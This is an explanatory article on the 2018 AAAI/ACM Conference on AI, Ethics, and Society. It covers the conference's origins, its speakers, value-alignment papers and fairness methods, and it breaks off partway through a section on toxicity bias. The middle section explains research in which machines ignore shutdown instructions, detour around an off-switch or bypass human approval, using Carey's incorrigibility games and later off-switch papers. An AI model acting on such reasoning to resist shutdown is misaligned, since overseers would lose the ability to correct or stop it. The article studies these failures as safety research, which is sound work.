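# The first AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (New Orleans, February 2018)

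## Why the conference was founded and how it was run

The AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) is an annual research conference on the ethical and social effects of artificial intelligence (AI). It first met in New Orleans from 1 to 3 February 2018, just before AAAI-18, the main annual meeting of AAAI, one of its two parent societies. Computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and economists discussed how to make machines act on human values, how to find bias in their decisions, what work machines might take from people, and who should regulate them.

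The parent societies are the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). AAAI is a nonprofit scientific society, founded in 1979, that promotes AI research and the responsible use of AI. ACM covers all of computing and is the field's largest educational and scientific society. Its Special Interest Group on Artificial Intelligence (SIGAI) sponsors conferences and publishes a newsletter, *AI Matters*. For AIES, AAAI handled the logistics, and SIGAI played a large part in funding and organising the student programme.

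### The case for a new conference

The call for papers went out on 20 September 2017 in ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017). The organisers named four areas of concern: value alignment (making an AI system's aims or conduct fit human values), data bias and data policy, regulation, and the displacement of workers. They argued that AI was spreading through daily life, that its effects on society were growing, and that "only a multi-disciplinary and multi-stakeholder effort" could find the best responses. The disciplines they had in mind were AI, computer science, ethics, philosophy, economics, sociology, psychology, law, history and politics.

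Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM and the University of Padova and one of the conference's founders, gave a reason for founding it in an interview with ACM. She said that work on AI ethics needed AI researchers together with sociologists, psychologists, philosophers and economists, and that no scientific conference existed where all of them could present their work and learn from one another.

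The call for papers suggested twelve topics, from fairness and transparency to "human-level AI" and "controlling AI". Submissions had to take a scientific approach and make clear what they added to earlier research. To accommodate the publishing habits of different fields, the organisers let authors print a one-page abstract in the proceedings and link to the full paper elsewhere, since some journals refuse work that has already appeared in conference proceedings. Final versions were due on 1 March 2018, a month after the meeting, so that authors could use what they had heard in discussion.

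The organisers prepared the conference quickly. In September they still had no chair for law. By the time a later version of the call appeared on PhilEvents, as *AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society*, they had found one and moved the full-paper deadline from 31 October to 15 November. Authors were to receive decisions on 15 December, which left a month for reviewing.

### Three years of workshops

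AAAI had already hosted three one-day workshops on the subject. The first met in Austin, Texas, on 25 January 2015, and the computer scientist Toby Walsh edited its papers. A speaker from Liverpool wrote in the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* that nearly all the talks drew on the trolley problem, in which a train will kill five people unless a bystander switches it to a track where it will kill one. Researchers asked whether it mattered that a computer made the choice, and whether a computer that only advised a human might lie to bring about the better outcome. Others worked on design, and many favoured a system that scores every option with a single number and picks the highest. During training, such a system might avoid situations in which a human would force it into a lower-scoring choice. "Corrigibility", a workshop paper by Nate Soares and three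 colleagues, dealt with that problem.

Much more of the second workshop, held in Phoenix on 13 February 2016, dealt with concerns about very capable AI. *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program* (Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues, 2016) lists seven talks and six posters in the morning, with "AI as a threat to or savior for humanity" among the topics. About a dozen researchers with grants from the Future of Life Institute presented in the afternoon. The institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, was distributing a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. The schedule in the institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) includes Benja Fallenstein on aligning superintelligence with human interests, Paul Christiano on human oversight and Stuart Russell on value alignment. Rossi and Vincent Conitzer of Duke University also spoke.

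The third workshop, held in San Francisco on 4 February 2017, ended with a panel titled "Value Alignment: what and how?". The programme in AAAI's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* also lists a talk by Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell on "The Off Switch", and separate talks on AI for social good and on teaching ethics to AI practitioners.

Many of the same people went on to AIES. Rossi and Conitzer joined its steering committee, as did Sven Koenig, an editor of *AI, Ethics, and Society, Papers from the 2016 AAAI Workshop* (Bonet, Koenig and colleagues, 2016). Four of the six organisers of the 2017 workshop reviewed papers for the new conference. The main change was that AIES gave law and economics a chair each. Neither the 2016 nor the 2017 workshop schedule has a session on either field, although both workshops listed the effect of AI on jobs as a topic.

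### Chairs, committees and sponsors

Four program chairs directed the selection of papers and speakers, one for each field:

- AI and jobs: Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard University who had chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers
- AI and law: Gary Marchant of Arizona State University
- AI and philosophy: Huw Price of Cambridge University
- AI itself: Francesca Rossi

AIES's *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society Program Guide* (2018) lists no general chair. Rossi came closest to the role. She led the welcome on the first morning and was the only program chair who also sat on the steering committee. Its other members were Conitzer, Koenig (for SIGAI), Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University (for AAAI) and Bobby Schnabel of the University of Colorado Boulder. A program committee of 44 reviewed the submissions, with help from additional reviewers.

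Six sponsors paid for students, invited speakers and social events, and for a lower registration fee. The Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports work on threats to civilisation, both existed largely to reduce catastrophic risks. The others were DeepMind's Ethics & Society unit, IBM Research AI, the accounting and consulting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, and Tulane University in New Orleans. The Partnership on AI sponsored the best paper award, which went jointly to a paper on explaining the decisions of learning systems and one on the rhetoric of an AI race.

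### Format and numbers

Each paper session lasted an hour. Four speakers each had ten minutes, including time for a few direct questions, and then joined a twenty-minute panel discussion. The eight sessions ran one after another in the same room, so attendees did not have to choose between a session on ethics and one on machine learning. Posters were displayed alongside the sessions.

In some of the joint discussions, the moderators collected several questions from the audience before anyone replied, and the panelists then picked which to answer. David Abel of Brown University, who had spoken at the 2016 workshop and wrote up many of the sessions in *AAAI 2018 Notes* (2018), could not always tell which answer went with which question. He was happier with another experiment, in which an artist, Michelle Royal, sat in the room and drew the phrases and images of each session on large boards.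 The organisers displayed the boards beside the posters.

Authors submitted 162 papers, according to a table in AIES's *Eighth AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, & Society* (2025), the programme guide for a later edition. The table gives the number accepted as 61, or 38 per cent, but the chairs' welcome text in the same guide gives 57. The list on the conference website, AIES's *Accepted Papers*, supports the higher figure, with 32 papers accepted for a talk and a poster and 29 for a poster only. The selection of talks changed slightly before the meeting. The website lists a talk on a formalisation of one of Kant's moral principles, but the 2018 programme guide has a paper on trust in healthcare AI in its place, which Abel heard presented.

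The main source for attendance is *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018), a retrospective by Benjamin Kuipers of the University of Michigan and Nicholas Mattei of IBM, published in *AI Matters* that April. Both served on the program committee, presented papers and held posts in SIGAI, and Mattei ran the student programme. Their verdict of "a resounding success" is therefore the organisers' own, but they support it with a concrete measure, that registration sold out at over 300 people. In the ACM interview, Rossi gave a figure of more than 250 participants, which is compatible if some people registered but did not attend. Both numbers are far higher than those for AAAI's 2016 workshops, which Albrecht and colleagues report had 25 to 65 participants each.

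Twenty students received free registration and a travel grant of $1,000. They came from computer science, law and philosophy, showed posters in their own session and had lunch with the invited speakers. There were 65 applicants according to the programme guide, and over 70 according to Kuipers and Mattei.

### The public panel and the invited talks

The conference opened on the evening of 1 February with a free public panel at Tulane University, titled "What will Artificial Intelligence bring? Discussing the advent and consequences of superhuman intelligence". Brent Venable of Tulane moderated the four panelists. Paula Boddington, a philosopher at Oxford, had just published a book on codes of ethics for AI. Wendell Wallach of Yale had co-written *Moral Machines*, a book on teaching robots right from wrong. Furman was an economist, and Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin worked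 on robotics and on machines that learn by trial and error.

The organisers' description of the evening in the AIES guide repeats, almost word for word, the concerns from the call for papers: value alignment, data handling and bias, regulation and workforce displacement. Apart from the title, it does not mention superhuman intelligence. Kuipers and Mattei report that the panel filled the auditorium and touched on all the major topics of the conference, including the future of AI. They do not record what any panelist thought about machines more intelligent than people, so the title is poor evidence that the conference treated that question in depth.

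Six invited speakers gave five talks over the next two days. A second panel, on technical standards, closed the Friday programme.

| Day | Speaker | Field | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad (MIT) | AI | The Moral Machine, an online experiment on driverless-car dilemmas |
| 2 February | Carol Rose (American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts) | Law | Civil rights and civil liberties |
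| 3 February | Richard Freeman (Harvard) | Jobs | Fears of mass job losses to AI and robots |
| 3 February | Patrick Lin (California Polytechnic State University) | Philosophy | Judgment calls that good values do not settle |
| 3 February | Tenzin Priyadarshi (MIT) | None assigned | Ethics, empathy and "extended intelligence" |

Freeman, a labour economist, began with an earlier scare about automation. In 1966 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had dismissed the "bogeyman of automation", saying that the world's problems in his generation and the next would be "problems of scarcity, not of intolerable abundance". In Freeman's account, Simon was right through the 1970s, as wages rose alongside productivity. By 2018, wages were stagnating while productivity grew, labour's share of income had fallen, wealth was as unequal as in the 1920s, and AI had begun to compete for jobs that demand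 thought.

According to Abel, Freeman then contrasted two camps. Futurists relied on AI experts, who expected machines to outdo people at many jobs in around 50 years and to automate all labour in about 125. Traditionalists relied on economic statistics, which showed no sign of a robot revolution. Productivity growth was weak, unemployment was low, and inequality had started to rise before AI could have caused it. Freeman did not think the statistics settled the matter, partly because productivity is hard to measure. He also warned against reading too much into demonstrations, since costs must fall and firms must reorganise before a robot barista that works in a demonstration could replace human baristas.

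Freeman's own position rested on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever gives up least by doing it, even when someone else is better at everything. On this view, machines would change who does what and who earns what, but would not abolish work. He proposed three "laws of roboeconomics": better machines can replace people more easily; as those machines get cheaper, they limit wages; and the effect on a person's income depends on who owns the robots. The problem for coming generations was therefore distribution. He discussed a robot tax, a global tax on capital, a universal basic income and stronger unions, but was mainly interested in ownership. He argued that workers needed a stake in capital beyond shares in their own employer.

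Furman replied with the traditionalist case that robots replace particular tasks more than whole jobs, a richer society buys more, and wages adjust. He pointed out that someone in the 1920s who predicted that machines would take 90 per cent of existing jobs would have been right, but that new jobs appeared anyway. He worried that if change came too fast, people might drop out of the workforce and inequality would grow. Although Furman was giving a rebuttal, neither economist forecast a world without jobs, and both feared a more unequal one. Freeman wanted to spread ownership, while Furman wanted to make work more rewarding and bring more people into it. Kuipers asked from the floor whether the goal should be to get work done as cheaply as possible at all, or to maintain a good society, but nobody answered him.

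The conference had a program chair and a keynote on jobs, but no paper session on the subject. Of the eight sessions, four were on AI, two on law and two on philosophy, and Furman chaired the ones on value alignment and on bias. The call had invited papers on AI and the workforce, but none of the 61 accepted titles is about employment or wages. The closest is a poster on bias in hiring. The organisers gave no reason, but economists may have preferred their own journals despite the abstract-only option.

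The last talk, by Tenzin Priyadarshi, was the only one outside the four fields, and it focused on the character of the people in the audience, while much of the programme concerned rules for machines or companies. Priyadarshi, a Buddhist monk, was chaplain at MIT and directed the Ethics Initiative at its Media Lab. In his abstract he described AI as mirroring and augmenting a desire for "exponential growth and global domination", and he asked whether people were putting the right questions to it. He also proposed thinking of AI as "extended intelligence", a view in which intelligence is distributed and not confined to the machine. Kuipers and Mattei write that in the talk he criticised the "Because we can!" attitude common among developers of new technology. He urged the audience to take moral responsibility for the systems they designed, with human well-being in mind.

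The conference reminded Kuipers of the first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence he had attended, in 1973. Both meetings had inspired him with the importance and breadth of their problems, and at both the papers were "all over the place", often with little connection to each other. AI had since grown into a large scientific and industrial enterprise, and he expected that growth to make the subject of AIES more important. The comparison is generous, but Kuipers was fair to suggest that the organisers had brought the disciplines together and that their papers did not yet form a common field.

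AIES has met every year since. By its eighth edition, in Madrid in October 2025, it was independent of the main AAAI conference. That edition accepted 238 of the 748 papers sent for review. AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities* lists the ninth for 12 to 14 October 2026 in Malmö, Sweden.

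## What value alignment meant, and which alignment researchers took part

Value alignment was first among the organisers' four areas of concern and the subject of the first paper session. The speakers did not share a definition of it, and researchers still don't. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 articles and found that definitions were diverse and often shallow, and that some articles gave none. Some authors wanted a machine and a person to share an objective function, the formula that scores outcomes, while others were concerned with which norms a society prefers.

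Speakers at AIES 2018 understood alignment in at least three ways: as following a society's norms and principles, matching the choices people say they would make, or accepting correction. A driverless car might do one of these without the others. For example, it could obey every traffic rule but keep driving when its passenger presses the stop button.

### Following norms and principles

AIES's *Sessions (Preliminary)* (2018) lists four papers for the value alignment session, three of which dealt with norms or principles. Collin Johnson and Benjamin Kuipers worked on robots that learn social norms for moving around. The other two papers started from values that people had already ranked.

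Maite Lopez-Sanchez of the University of Barcelona and five colleagues asked how a society should choose its norms. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) had already described how two candidate norms can relate. They may exclude each other, one may substitute for the other, or one may be a more general version of the other. For AIES the team added moral values. Each norm promotes some values and may demote others, and the society ranks the values. The team then wrote the choice of norms as a linear program, a standard way to find the highest total score under fixed constraints. Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues did the same in a companion paper, *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*.

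Suppose a town must choose between two conflicting rules for driverless cars: give way to pedestrians everywhere, or give way only at crossings. The program selects the first rule if the residents rank safety above speed, and the second if they rank speed above safety. Nobody needs a program to choose between two rules, but with a hundred, many of them in conflict, nobody could check every consistent set by hand.

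Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Value-aligned AI*, later defined value alignment as designing systems whose behaviour conforms to a society's moral values and preferences. McKinlay and colleagues thought that a definition from this group, centred on norm preference, was very different from others in the literature. They had a point, because the group's program aligns a set of norms with a society's values, but someone must still build a system that obeys those norms.

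*Preferences and ethical principles in decision making*, by Andrea Loreggia, Nicholas Mattei, Francesca Rossi and Brent Venable, applied a similar idea to one person's decisions. They represented both the person's preferences and the ethical priorities as CP-nets (conditional preference networks), which can express preferences that depend on circumstances, such as white wine with fish but red with meat. They then measured how far apart the two rankings were.

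One standard measure, the Kendall tau distance, counts the pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite order. A passenger in a hurry might rank a street past a school first, the main road second and the ring road third. An ethical ranking for the hour when school ends might put the main road first, the ring road second and the school street last. Two of the three pairs are in opposite order. Exact counting soon becomes impractical, since ten yes-or-no features produce 1,024 options and more than half a million pairs. Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues therefore developed approximations in *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (2018) and tested them against the Kendall tau distance.

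If the two rankings are close enough, the person gets their first choice. If not, the procedure moves down the person's ranking until it reaches an option close enough to the ethical one. In the experiments, following the ethical principles did not make decisions significantly worse by the person's own preferences. This result is useful for judging how much a person gives up by complying, but it could not show that the principles were good, because the procedure takes them as given, just as the linear program takes the town's ranking as given.

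### Matching what people say they prefer

Iyad Rahwan and Edmond Awad of MIT collected the public's moral preferences through their online game, the Moral Machine, in which players choose whom a driverless car should spare in a crash. According to the abstract in AIES's *Invited Talks* (2018), the game had gathered 40 million decisions from 3 million people in 200 countries and territories. Countries fell into large clusters with different moral preferences, and the differences correlated with modern institutions and deep cultural traits.

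The obvious objection is that the scenarios are unrealistic, because a real car seldom faces a choice between two certain deaths. Its information about who is in the road is uncertain, and its best option is usually to brake. People who choose to play an online game may also differ from the general public.

A defender can reply that the experiment describes attitudes and does not prescribe what a car should do. Simple dilemmas are useful for describing attitudes because they show which differences between potential victims matter to people. This defence fits the data, but the speakers hoped to do more than describe. Their title included the phrase "Path to Universal Machine Ethics", and they wrote that the results could help progress towards "socially acceptable principles".

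The regional differences make that approach hard to apply. A car that matches local opinion must change whom it would spare when it drives from one cluster of countries into another, while a car that matches the world average may satisfy neither cluster. The 40 million decisions cannot settle which policy is better, since that is itself a moral question.

### Accepting correction: the off-switch game

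Ryan Carey's paper, "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework", was about whether a machine would let people stop it. Researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it or shut it down. The topic had come up at the earlier workshops, in the 2015 paper "Corrigibility" and the 2017 talk on "The Off Switch". The talk was based on a model that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues had proposed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), and Carey was replying to that model.

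In the off-switch game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, it does not know. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Switching off is worth 0. A rational human who knows U allows the action if U is positive and stops it otherwise, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. On average, waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the expected value. Without the human, the best the robot can do is max(E[U], 0), the better of always acting and always stopping. Waiting can never be worse:

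E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose U is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains 6 by deferring because it learns from the human's answer which case it is in. Nobody has to program it to respect the off switch if it is uncertain about what the human wants and treats the human's decision as evidence.

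The result depends on the robot's prior, the probabilities it starts with. If a programmer mistakenly gives the bad case a probability of zero, the robot expects 10 from either acting or deferring, so it no longer gains by deferring. If it also expects the human to press the switch by mistake once in a hundred times, deferring is worth only 9.9, and the robot acts, even though the true value of acting is still −2. Pressing the switch does not change its estimate, because evidence cannot raise a probability from zero under the usual rule for updating beliefs. The robot must therefore attribute the press to human error.

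With the correct prior, the robot could defer even to a very unreliable human. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability p in either case, deferring is worth 6 − 14p, which is better than switching off until p reaches 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If the prior is wrong, the robot acts alone whenever it expects any human error.

### Carey's argument

Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, made this point with a different mistake, a wrong sign in the machine's reward function. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a human and a machine have the same goal, but only the human knows what it is, and the machine learns about it from what the human does.

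In Carey's basic game, the machine can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. One machine in ten has the faulty formula 2 + 52θ, which values the risky option at 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so a faulty machine takes the risky option whatever the human tells it about θ. In 5 per cent of games the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all games. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other games can't make up for this loss, and the human can expect to lose overall whatever orders they give.

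Carey then tried a series of repairs:

| Repair | What the faulty machine does | Expected value for the human |
|---|---|---|
| A shutdown instruction that the machine can weigh for itself | Ignores it | Negative |
| Hard-coded obedience to the instruction | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded obedience, but with a route that avoids the button | Takes the detour | Negative |
| The same, with a reward of 100 for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a machine that works properly | 0 |
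| The same, with compensation for shutting down, and a detour that costs 0.01 | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The same, with compensation for shutting down, and a detour that earns 0.01 | Takes the detour | Negative |

The value is 0.9 because nine machines in ten work and take the safe option, while the faulty one shuts down and earns nothing. The compensation in the last two rows is a simple version of "utility indifference", an idea from Stuart Armstrong of Oxford. The machine's reward for shutting down equals its expected reward for carrying on. Whether this works depends on a difference of 0.02 in the reward for a detour, and Carey thought a small gain from avoiding the button was as realistic as a small loss. For instance, the machine might find another use for the button's parts.

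He also considered a machine that first checks how well it predicts human orders, and defers permanently if it predicts them badly. This fails if the machine cannot tell two actions apart, because it may predict perfectly that the human will choose "the action" and then always carry out the wrong one. If the right one was shutting down, the machine never obeys the instruction.

Carey did not dispute the theorems about the off-switch game, which hold if the machine's prior and reward function are correct. He objected that people need a shutdown button most when something else has gone wrong, so the button should not depend on the rest of the system being free of serious errors. He wanted a small module, simple enough to verify, that could override everything else, and a machine that had some incentive to keep the module and none to remove it. He thought such a design was feasible but did not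 supply one.

His games have only a few states and he chose the numbers himself, so they do not show how often a real system would resist shutdown. They do show, by counterexample, that uncertainty about human values does not guarantee obedience.

### Replies and later results

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) records a debate between Smitha Milli and colleagues and Carey over whether a machine's disobedience was "a feature" or "a bug". People give mistaken orders, and Milli's group had proved that a machine with correct beliefs does no harm on average by departing from them. Carey answered that the people holding the button cannot assume the machine's beliefs are correct. The two sides agreed on the mathematics but disagreed about whether designers should plan for a machine with correct beliefs or one whose beliefs might be wrong.

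A robot can also defer too much. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes one so uncertain that it keeps asking and is too inefficient to be useful. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave discussed the same problem in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, using the example of a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug. They showed that the original result also depends on the game lasting one round. Over 100 rounds, a robot that hears "shut off" after proposing a bad action does better to stay on and propose another. Letting the human answer "wait" as well as "shut off" removes that particular incentive. In a comment on the post, one of them defended the original model against Carey, arguing that any method can fail if programmers implement it wrongly and that the model's inventors had never believed it solved corrigibility under his assumptions.

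Even a correct prior and a rational human don't ensure that an assistant will always defer, if the human and the assistant know different things. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) gave the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. The four combinations are equally likely. Code for version 1.0 is worth +3 on the right system and −1 on the wrong one, while code for version 2.0 is worth +5 and −5 respectively. If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, for an average of 1. If the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, the average rises to 1.75. The best assistant therefore sometimes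 bypasses the human, even without a programming error. Stuart Russell, who helped devise the original game, co-wrote the paper.

Carey later defined the goal more exactly in *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), which set out a formal property, "shutdown instructability", and proved that it implies appropriate shutdown behaviour and avoids harm to the user. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offered the first complete formal solution for the off-switch game, including versions with many steps and partial information. His design has four safety scores, for deference, keeping the switch usable, truthfulness and low impact, and a fifth score for the task itself. They are ranked in strict order of priority, so no amount of task reward, even a mistaken one, can outweigh the safety scores. This comes close to what Carey asked for, but programmers must still get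 the safety scores right, and a reversed sign in one of them would bring Carey's problem back.

### Lin's objection

Patrick Lin, the invited speaker on philosophy, doubted that good values would be enough even if engineers could build them in. He saw a large class of decisions between right and wrong that were "not-wrong but also not-right", where good values conflict and people disagree on the answer. His examples came from driverless cars, and he chose everyday matters such as a car's position in its lane rather than the crash scenarios of the Moral Machine.

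A car passing a cyclist can move out to leave more room, but this brings its passengers closer to the oncoming traffic. Traffic rules allow a range of positions. A survey would produce an average, but if Lin is right, there is no correct answer for the average to estimate. The off-switch game doesn't fit this case either, because it assumes that the human knows whether U is positive, and here the human can make a decision but has no such fact to pass on.

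The car must still be somewhere in the lane, so in practice the manufacturer makes the judgement call when it chooses the default setting. Value alignment therefore still has a purpose under Lin's argument, but someone has to choose between acceptable answers and justify the choice on grounds other than its being the right one.

### How far alignment researchers took part

Alignment researchers spoke at the conference, reviewed papers and contributed money, but only one accepted paper was about keeping a machine open to correction. Carey wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risks of highly capable AI. MIRI's *New paper* calls him an assistant research fellow, and he acknowledged the institute's support in the 2017 preprint. The conference version lists his affiliation as Ought, another nonprofit, because he had left MIRI by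 then. MIRI included the AIES call for papers in the same newsletter that announced his departure, so alignment researchers could have heard about the conference before the deadline.

A broader definition would add a few speakers, such as Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, who wrote with Stephen Cave about the idea of an AI race. Freedman was the first author of a poster on adapting a kidney exchange algorithm "to Align with Human Values". She later examined the off-switch game but would not have counted as an alignment researcher in 2018, so any tally depends heavily on the date used.

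At least three of the 44 program committee members worked on risks from advanced AI: Russell, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind, and Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. They had some say in which papers the conference accepted. The committee list in the AIES programme guide does not show who reviewed which paper, so it is unknown whether Russell helped judge a critique of his own model. The list also does not show whether any of the three came to New Orleans.

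The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Future of Life Institute were two of the six sponsors. Their funding shows that funders concerned with catastrophic risk thought the meeting worth supporting, but not that they influenced the programme. The institute was also linked to one of the papers on ethical principles, because slides by Rossi (2017) on its website name Loreggia as a postdoctoral researcher on her project. MIRI's website also has slides by Rossi, on merging a person's preferences with a moral ranking that takes priority. Rossi, the program chair for AI, was thus in contact with people who worked on long-term risk, although her own research was about ethical limits on ordinary decisions.

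No public list of attendees exists, so the number of alignment researchers in the audience is unknown. The 101 rejected submissions are also unknown, and some may have been on alignment. The surviving records suggest that alignment research had a small place at the conference, less prominent than at the 2016 workshop, where Fallenstein, Christiano and Russell all spoke. It was more visible a year later, when the accepted talks at AIES included two papers with "AI Alignment" in their titles by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who was first author on "The Off-Switch Game".

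The wider separation between the two fields has lasted. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences, including AIES, between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between authors in the same field. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links, compared with 21.5 per cent when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

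Their evidence that a few people connect the fields is weaker. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the groups, but the figure was almost as high, 52.9 per cent, with random labels. The study sorted papers by keywords, with "corrigibility" on the safety side. It measured joint authorship, so it would miss a safety researcher who read or argued with work in ethics. Of the authors with at least two papers, 51 per cent had used keywords from both fields, which suggests that the subjects overlap more than the teams do.

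## Bias, fairness and transparency

Bias and fairness were the subject of the second paper session on 2 February and of several posters. Bias is a systematic difference, which the task cannot justify, in how a system treats groups of people. Most of the papers on value alignment took a ranking of values as given, whereas researchers who worked on bias had something easier to measure. They could count a system's decisions and mistakes for each group, though people disagree about which of these counts should be equal.

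### Equal decisions or equal errors

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018), a poster from Stanford and Google, uses three standard definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires a system to make positive decisions at the same rate in every group. Equality of odds requires every group to have the same false positive rate (the share of actual negatives that the system marks as positive) and the same false negative rate (the share of actual positives that it misses). A weaker version, equality of opportunity, requires equal error rates only among people with one particular true outcome, such as those who would repay a loan.

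Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 people in group A would repay but only 20 in group B. A bank that could predict perfectly would lend to those 80 people. Its decisions would satisfy equality of odds because it would make no errors, but it would approve 60 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B. To reach demographic parity with 40 loans to each group, it would have to refuse 20 people in group A who would repay and lend to 20 in group B who would default. This would violate equality of odds, because the false negative rate would be 33 per cent in A and zero in B, and the false positive rate would be zero in A and 25 per cent in B.

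Better prediction does not remove the conflict. If a share b of a group would repay, the bank's approval rate for that group is

b × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − b) × false positive rate

When the groups repay at different rates but have the same error rates, their approval rates can match only if the bank approves good and bad borrowers equally often, which makes its predictions worthless. Zhang and colleagues call the two goals "generally incongruent" in a footnote. A designer has to choose between them, and the choice depends partly on why the groups differ. Someone who blames past discrimination for the lower repayment rate may accept more errors to reach equal approval rates.

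### A second network that guesses a person's sex

Deleting a protected attribute, such as sex, from the data does not remove bias, because other facts about a person are correlated with that attribute. Zhang and colleagues instead trained two networks against each other. One, the predictor, estimates, for example, whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The other, the adversary, predicts the person's sex from the predictor's output. If the output improves the adversary's predictions, it contains information about sex, and the predictor's training penalises this.

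The kind of fairness the method enforces depends on what the adversary receives. For demographic parity, it receives only the output. For equality of odds, it also receives the person's true income bracket, so the output helps the adversary only when it reveals something about sex that the true bracket does not.

At each step the adversary adjusts its weights to guess better, and the predictor moves its own weights against the direction

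∇L_P − proj(∇L_P) − α∇L_A

L_P and L_A are the losses of the predictor and the adversary, which measure how wrong each is, and ∇ is the slope of a loss with respect to the predictor's weights. The first term makes the predictions more accurate. The second is the part of the first that lies along the slope of L_A, and subtracting it keeps the first term from also improving the adversary's guesses. The third makes the adversary's guesses worse, and α sets how strongly.

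The authors proved that the chosen definition of fairness holds if both networks converge and the best possible adversary gains nothing from the output. They acknowledged that one part of the proof relies on assumptions that neural networks usually violate, so the experiment matters more. They tested the method on US census records, aiming for equality of odds. The last two rows of this table are calculated from the counts they published.

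| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |
| Share predicted to earn over $50,000 | 8.2% | 11.8% | 25.4% | 21.9% |
| Share of those predictions that were right | 73% | 51% | 75% | 78% |

The method worked by its own standard, as overall accuracy fell only from 86.0 to 84.5 per cent and the remaining differences in error rates between the sexes were not statistically significant. However, it equalised the error rates largely by adding errors. False positives among women rose from 120 to 313, and the number of high-earning men it missed rose from 1,194 to 1,416.

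After the correction, men were still almost twice as likely as women to be predicted high earners, because 30 per cent of the men and 11 per cent of the women actually were. The correction also made a high-earner prediction less reliable for women than for men, which would matter to anyone using the model to grant credit. Before the correction, about three in four of both the men and the women predicted to be high earners actually were. Afterwards, the figure was 78 per cent for men and 51 per cent for women.

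The authors also tested the method on word analogies. Asked to complete "he is to she as doctor is to", the original model gave "nurse", "nanny" and "fiancée". The corrected model still ranked "nurse" first, but followed it with "obstetrician" and "pediatrician". The authors attributed the first result to "nurse" being the closest word to "doctor" in their data.

They described the training as "hard to get right and often touchy", because poorly chosen settings soon made it fail. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022) described both tasks as proofs of concept and said it was still unclear how much bias the method could remove. It added that nobody had yet applied such methods to large language models or studied how to measure gender when the data have no label for it.

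### Why "I am a gay man" looked toxic

In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) looked for bias in how a model treated words, because often nobody knows the sex, religion or sexuality of the people who write or read a text. They worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds software for finding abusive comments. They trained their model on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labelled as toxic if they were rude or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Early versions of the model gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

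The cause was the training data, which had too few harmless comments containing the word "gay" for the model to learn that the word itself was not toxic. The word appeared in 3 per cent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 per cent of all comments. If about 9.6 per cent of the training comments were toxic, as in the team's test set, then about 58 per cent of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic.

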